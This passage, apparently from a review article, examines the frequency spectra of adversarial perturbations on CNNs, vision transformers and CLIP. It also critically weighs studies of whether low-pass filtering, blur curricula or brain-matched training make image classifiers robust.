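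The phase attack mainly changed low frequencies in images when targeting the transformers and high frequencies when targeting ResNet-50. Restricting the attack to the highest frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50, but this was the least effective version against ViT-B.

That improvement should be impossible for a perfect search, because an attack on all phases could change only the high ones. The same problem affects the main result. The pixel attack can produce any valid image, including every image that the phase attack produces, so if the phase attack does more damage at the same total change, the pixel attack has missed a better perturbation. The finding is therefore best read as a warning that, in tests of transformers, an ordinary gradient search over pixels can overlook damaging low-frequency changes. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack on Swin-S, described earlier, also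 suggests that weak searches make some transformers look more robust than they are.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this. They moved an image in small steps from its original to its attacked version and recorded how the features near the end of the network changed. In ViT-B and Swin-B, the path through feature space had sharp turns for the pixel attack but was nearly straight for the phase attack. A straighter path should be easier for a gradient search to follow.

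Transformers seem to depend more on phase than convolutional networks do. When Kim and colleagues combined the phases of one picture with the magnitudes of another, ViT-B predicted the class of the phase picture 33.9% of the time and ResNet-50 2.0% of the time. Both networks almost never predicted the class of the magnitude picture. Phase carries most of the information about where things are in an image, so this result suggests that transformers rely more on layout.

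Another of their tests is less informative. ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy after they reduced all magnitudes by 90%, which they take as evidence that magnitude matters less than phase. But multiplying every magnitude by 0.1 only makes the whole picture ten times darker. It does not change the relative strengths of the waves, which carry the information in the magnitudes.

### Conflicting spectra

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* supports the usual pattern with another kind of filtering. It compares accuracy on clean and attacked images blurred by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, standard CNNs were almost equally accurate on both when the blur was heavy. As the blur decreased, their accuracy on attacked images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. For ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than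 on clean ones under heavy blur, so the low and middle frequencies of the perturbation were reducing accuracy. The results were similar on two other datasets and with four attacks, including AutoAttack.

This method also filters the image after the attack and removes useful detail along with the perturbation. Adversarially trained CNNs showed an early gap much like the transformers' gap, so training can produce the transformer pattern in a CNN.

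In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) found the opposite. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with DeepFool, which searches for a very small change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary. The perturbations against ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger ResNet with more pre-training, were concentrated in low frequencies, while those against ViT-B/16 were spread over almost the entire spectrum.

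The choice of attack could account for part of the disagreement. DeepFool normally measures perturbation size by Euclidean length and follows the gradient itself, so it avoids the high frequencies that the sign step adds in ℓ∞ PGD. The same ResNet's perturbations could therefore look low-frequency in one study and high-frequency in another. The choice of attack doesn't explain why the ViT's perturbations were more spread out, but the patchify stem might. The stem processes each square patch separately, so the gradient can jump at patch borders, and sharp jumps contain many frequencies.

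The results also depend on how frequency is measured. Paul and Chen show the energy at each frequency, while the half-power frequency used by Caro and colleagues depends on total energy. Because there are far more high frequencies than low ones, both descriptions of ImageNet ResNets could be correct. The early CIFAR-10 results are less comparable, since perturbations on that dataset tend towards higher frequencies anyway.

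Paul and Chen also repeated Yin and colleagues' noise test with single waves. A baseline ResNet-50 made the most errors at high frequencies, although its adversarial perturbations were mainly low-frequency. These results can differ because the waves, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not adapted to the image or the network. Training also seemed to matter a lot in the noise test. The median error rate was 40.4% for the baseline, 16.4% for a large BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. The BiT, a CNN with more pre-training and far more weights than the baseline, was much closer to the transformer than to the smaller CNN.

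CLIP appears to be a further exception. Its image encoder is a vision transformer, but Nie and colleagues describe it as most sensitive to middle and high frequencies. They measured how the energy of the loss gradient is distributed across frequencies in four versions of the encoder. The final number in each version's name is the width of a token's square in pixels, except in the last, where it is the width of the input image, which is 336 pixels instead of 224.

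| Encoder | Low frequencies | Middle and high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 9.8% | 90.2% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| CLIP-L/14@336 | 5.2% | 94.8% |

These totals depend heavily on how many frequencies count as low. If the low band ends at 30 cycles, as in one of their band-limited attacks, it contains 5.6% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image and 2.5% in a 336-pixel one. The low band would then have about twice its proportional share of the energy in all four encoders, and the larger image size would explain the lower figure in the last row. On that assumption, CLIP's gradient has more energy per frequency in the low band, even though the high frequencies have more energy in total.

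The weighted-sum rule for ℓ2 attacks given earlier implies that an attack confined to a band with 10% of the energy needs a perturbation about three times as long as an unrestricted attack does. The low-frequency ℓ∞ attacks of Nie and colleagues needed about eight times the radius, so the ℓ∞ limit, the search or CLIP's training on captioned images may also contribute.

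## Does relying on low frequencies make a classifier robust?

The perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks are lower in frequency than those that fool standard ones. If adversarially trained networks are robust because they rely on coarse detail, other methods, such as blurring the images, should give the same protection with less computation. Several groups have tried such methods since 2021. Most of the gains are small, and the larger ones depend on the dataset or come from tests that used only the PGD attack.

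### The evidence from correlations

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) argued that a preference for low frequencies partly explains robustness. They began with networks trained both to classify images and to match recordings from an animal's visual cortex. The table compares two of these with ordinary networks of the same design, all trained on greyscale images. The last column gives the half-power frequency of the perturbations in cycles per pixel.

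| Network and data | Recordings | ℓ∞ radius at which half of attacks succeed | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | none | 1.25/255 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | mouse | 2.89/255 | 0.316 |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | none | 1.84/255 | 0.316 |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | monkey | 2.46/255 | 0.306 |

The mouse network fits the hypothesis well, but the monkey network fits it poorly. Attacks on the monkey network needed a radius a third larger, even though the spectrum of its perturbations hardly changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the monkey recordings also carry robust features that are not low-frequency. At the image sizes in these experiments, a typical mouse V1 neuron responds most strongly to about 2.7 cycles per image, and a typical monkey V1 neuron to about 16.3.

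They also made hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another. The ordinary ResNet-18 favoured the low-frequency picture only when that picture supplied all frequencies up to at least 53% of the maximum, whereas the mouse network needed only 37%.

Among 17 networks trained on colour CIFAR-10 images, those with lower half-power frequencies took larger perturbations to fool. Two of the 17 were interventions that put a fixed preprocessing layer in front of a ResNet-18. One layer applied a Gaussian blur, which Li and colleagues report works as a defence. The other kept only the 512 patterns that vary most across the training images, which in photographs are mostly low-frequency. Each attack had to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class, so the measured perturbation sizes overstate what an attacker who accepts any error would need.

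Seven of the 17 models had gone through adversarial training, which could produce both robustness and low-frequency perturbations without one causing the other. The same doubt applies to *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, which measured how single units respond to striped patterns. The preferred frequencies in robust networks were closer to those of monkey V1, but these networks had become robust by means other than changing their preferred frequencies.

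### The human frequency channel

A rival idea is that robustness depends on using the same middle band of frequencies that people use. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people to sort faint greyscale photographs into 16 categories and ran 76 networks on the same task. Each photograph had noise in one of seven octave-wide frequency bands. The less noise it took to cut accuracy to 50%, the more the person or network depended on that band.

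People depended on a spatial-frequency channel one octave wide, at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore still caused the networks to make errors. ViT-B, a vision transformer, had the narrowest channel of the networks, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest.

Among the ten adversarially trained networks, all ResNet-50s trained at different strengths, the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under PGD. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with ten data points three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variance on average. The more robust networks also had wider, less human channels, which counts against the idea that a narrower channel improves robustness. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing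 the channel might help, but they leave the question of cause open.

### Training networks towards one band

Zhenan Shao and colleagues (2026; not the Shao and colleagues who compared vision transformers) tested both ideas by intervention in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. The 2026 paper cites the 2023 study as linking robustness to concentration on the human channel, although the correlation among adversarially trained networks was in the opposite direction.

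The study started with seven ResNet-18 networks from earlier work. Each had learned to match brain scans from one region of the human ventral stream, the chain of areas that recognises objects. Networks matched to later regions were more robust. Three control networks had learned to match random signals or scans from the wrong images. The table shows how the share of perturbation energy in each of four frequency bands correlated with the gain in robustness across these ten networks.

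| Band, cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The pattern held for other radii, ℓ2 attacks and one-step attacks. But the shares must add up to 100%, so when one band's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall. Robustness also rose along the sequence of brain regions, so anything else that changed steadily along that sequence would correlate with robustness almost as strongly.

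To separate cause from correlation, Zhenan Shao and colleagues trained new networks on images in which only one band was still informative. They replaced the phase φ of each wave, which sets its position in the image, with

$$\phi'(u,v) = \angle\left(M(u,v)\,e^{i\phi(u,v)} + (1-M(u,v))\,e^{i\phi_r(u,v)}\right)$$

where φ_r is a random phase, ∠ takes the angle of a complex number, and the mask M is 1 inside the chosen band and 0 far outside it. Every wave keeps its strength, so the image still contains fine and coarse detail outside the band, but that detail is meaningless. A network that relies on it will get training labels wrong. Filtering is a weaker push, because it removes the other bands from some images without making them misleading.

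They altered 30% or 50% of the training images, left the test images unchanged and trained five networks per setting. The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks had come to rely on the intended band. Preserving the human channel lowered robustness, and altering more of the images lowered it further. Preserving low frequencies, in three versions with different cut-offs, left robustness about the same or raised it slightly. Networks trained with some images that preserved the human channel and others that preserved the lowest band had spectra most like those of the brain-matched networks, but they were less robust than networks trained in the ordinary way.

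A second comparison used the brain-matched networks' training recipe, including its pre-trained weights. One low-frequency network shifted toward low frequencies about twice as far as the brain-matched networks had, but it was no more robust than any of them. Another shifted up to four times as far, but it was only as robust as the network matched to brain region LO, whose reliance on low frequencies had barely changed.

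A shift towards low frequencies is therefore not enough to produce the robustness of the brain-matched networks, though it may contribute. When the group scrambled one frequency band and preserved the rest, scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced robustness more than scrambling the human channel. Training on filtered images, the more common method, produced less precise shifts and did not improve robustness.

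It is unclear why the human channel should do harm. One possibility, which the study did not test, is that a network relying on the middle band gives the attacker many more small changes that add up. In a 224×224 image, about 7,400 of the 50,176 frequencies lie between 28 and 56 cycles, and only about 40 lie below 3.5.

Zhenan Shao and colleagues think that matching a network to the brain changes how it arranges categories in its feature space, and that its reliance on lower frequencies is a by-product. Their frequency-biased networks were no closer than ordinary ones to the brain's responses in the latest region of the stream, though one version was slightly closer in two earlier regions.

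The experiments used only ResNet-18, 50 ImageNet classes and ℓ∞ PGD at radii from 1/255 to 7/255. The gains might differ in size under AutoAttack. Scrambling half the training images could also reduce overall accuracy, which would hide part of any benefit from low frequencies.

### A constraint that worked on one dataset

An earlier intervention acted on the loss. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, penalised networks for giving different scores to an image and its filtered versions:

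$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda_1\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{low}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{high}})\rVert_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the list of class scores, and x_low and x_high are low-pass and high-pass versions of the image. Setting λ₂ to zero favours low frequencies alone. The table gives the best robust accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.03, about 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Small ImageNet has ten broad categories.

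| Dataset | Low-frequency penalty | High-frequency penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | not reported | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 36% |

The low-frequency penalty helped only on SVHN, where an ordinary network already gets most of its information from low frequencies and is fairly insensitive to fine noise. Even there, robust accuracy fell from 41% to 0% when the filtered image kept a 20×20 block of the lowest frequencies instead of a 12×12 block. On CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, the useful information is spread across the spectrum, and networks did better when they had to give consistent scores from low and high frequencies. That result is hard to explain if robustness comes from relying on low frequencies.

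The larger figures need checking with AutoAttack. A network can also reduce these penalties by shrinking all its scores, which can itself affect an attack. Bernhard and colleagues followed published guidelines for detecting gradient masking, but 41% is surprisingly close to the 54% they got from adversarial training on SVHN.

They also added the penalties to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 84% clean and 55% robust accuracy. The best low-frequency penalty raised robust accuracy to 60% but cut clean accuracy to 79%. A high-frequency penalty also reached 60% and kept clean accuracy at 84%. The improvement therefore did not depend on favouring low frequencies.

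### Attacks within the band that remains

Suppose a classifier f sits behind a sharp low-pass filter B. Because the filter is linear, a perturbation δ changes its output as follows:

$$f(B(x+\delta)) = f(Bx + B\delta)$$

The filter removes the high-frequency part of δ, so the attacker can't use high frequencies to change the classifier's output. If δ contains only low frequencies, however, Bδ = δ and the filter doesn't weaken the attack.

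Whether the classifier ends up more robust depends on what the deleted band was contributing. Take a weighted sum whose score for the correct class leads by m_L from low frequencies and m_H from high ones, and let w_L and w_H be the weights in each band. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label has length

$$\frac{m_L+m_H}{\sqrt{\lVert w_L\rVert^2+\lVert w_H\rVert^2}} \;\text{ without the filter and }\; \frac{m_L}{\lVert w_L\rVert} \;\text{ with it.}$$

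If the weights in each band have length 1, the results are:

| Lead from low frequencies | Lead from high frequencies | Shortest perturbation, unfiltered | Shortest perturbation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.00 |

Filtering helps here only if the low band contributes at least 2.4 times as much to the lead as the high band does. Otherwise, filtering weakens the classifier's evidence more than it limits the attacker. The threshold is only illustrative, because a real network can learn new weights for the remaining band, but it suggests why SVHN and CIFAR-10 could respond differently to the same constraint.

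Bernhard and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images containing only the 12×12 block of lowest frequencies. The network became less sensitive to fine noise, but perturbations made against it concentrated in the low frequencies, whereas those made against an ordinary network were spread over the spectrum. This fits Yin and colleagues' argument about why blurring fails, and Huang and colleagues' results for similar networks.

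Restricting a classifier to low frequencies also leaves the attacker many values to change. Keeping the lower half of the frequencies in each direction of a 224×224 colour image leaves 37,632 values, a quarter of the original number. By the √d rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this reduction should only halve the vulnerability.

A stricter low-pass filter removes more of the frequencies an attacker could use, but it also lowers accuracy more. Li and colleagues put a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels in front of their network. This halves the amplitude of a wave with four cycles across a CIFAR-10 image and reduces that of a wave with eight cycles to 6%. Clean accuracy with this blur was about 90%, and stronger blurs lowered it further. When Bernhard and colleagues used only one of their two penalties, clean CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 74% to 92% and was lowest at the strictest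 low-frequency setting. Moderate blur improved the performance of Li and colleagues' networks on corrupted images, but too much blur worsened it.

### When filtering helps

Filtering is more useful against an attacker who does not know about it. On all three datasets, Bernhard and colleagues found that perturbations transferred less well in both directions between an ordinary network and a low-pass one as the filter became stricter. When an attacker develops a perturbation on an ordinary network, the target's filter removes some of its frequencies.

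Weak attacks also make filters seem more effective than they are. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its strong edges. They trained EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 with and without the filter, and with added random noise.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Main ℓ∞ attack, about 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.51 |
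|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 58.5% |

The filter alone lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points and gave almost no protection against the main ℓ∞ attack. It gave more protection against the one-step and ℓ2 attacks, and more still when applied after the noise. Stalder and colleagues argue that the two are complementary because noise moves the image out of thin regions where the classifier errs, while filtering moves it back towards natural images.

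Part of the combined gain comes from the noise disrupting the attack. When the attack averaged over many noise samples, accuracy fell from 36.5% to 18.9%. The gain also shrank with adversarial training. The combination raised a wide ResNet's accuracy from 58.3% to 67.2% under ordinary AutoAttack, but only to 62.4% under a version that accounts for the noise. That is still a gain of about 4 points, with a loss of about 1 point in clean accuracy. However, the defence applies its filter 50 times to each test image, and Athalye and colleagues identified such long computations as one cause of unusable gradients.

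### From blurred to sharp images, and transformers

Two recent studies imitate infant vision, which starts out blurred. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only blurred CIFAR-10 images at first, then on mostly sharp ones. The error rate on corrupted images fell from 24.6% to 17.6%. The success rate of PGD attacks at 2/255 fell much less, from 54.3% to 50.4%. The attack was also probably weak, since 20-step PGD at the same radius left the standard ResNet-50 of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba with only 11.7% accuracy.

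Adding the blur to ℓ2 adversarial training did not improve the results. PGD succeeded on 21.0% of images without the blur and 21.4% with it, while clean error rose from 6.2% to 9.0%. An earlier method that blurs the network's internal feature maps did better against PGD (46.2%) but had a higher error rate on corrupted images (27.9%).

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined blur with weaker colour and lower sensitivity to contrast, and gradually eased all three during training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%. But the ℓ∞ radius was only 0.001, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

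When Lu and colleagues trained networks with one factor at a time, contrast produced most of the improvement in robustness, and blur mainly helped with blurred and compressed images. Their contrast step deletes frequency components whose amplitude is below a threshold, whatever their frequency. In photographs, the weak components mostly have high frequencies, so this step also removes a lot of fine detail, but it can keep strong fine patterns that a blur would lose. Selecting components by amplitude may matter more than the average frequency of what remains.

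The evidence for transformers is less direct. Lu and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16 in the same way, but for these models they report reliance on shape over texture, not adversarial robustness. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports results for a ViT fine-tuned on blurred or noisy ImageNet images. No attacker optimises the blur or noise, so despite the paper's title, its tests measure robustness to corruption.

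Low-pass filtering may help transformers less than CNNs. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* found in its tests that attacks on transformers worked largely through low and middle frequencies, so a low-pass filter would leave much of such an attack in place. The paper therefore recommends that defences for transformers concentrate on those bands.
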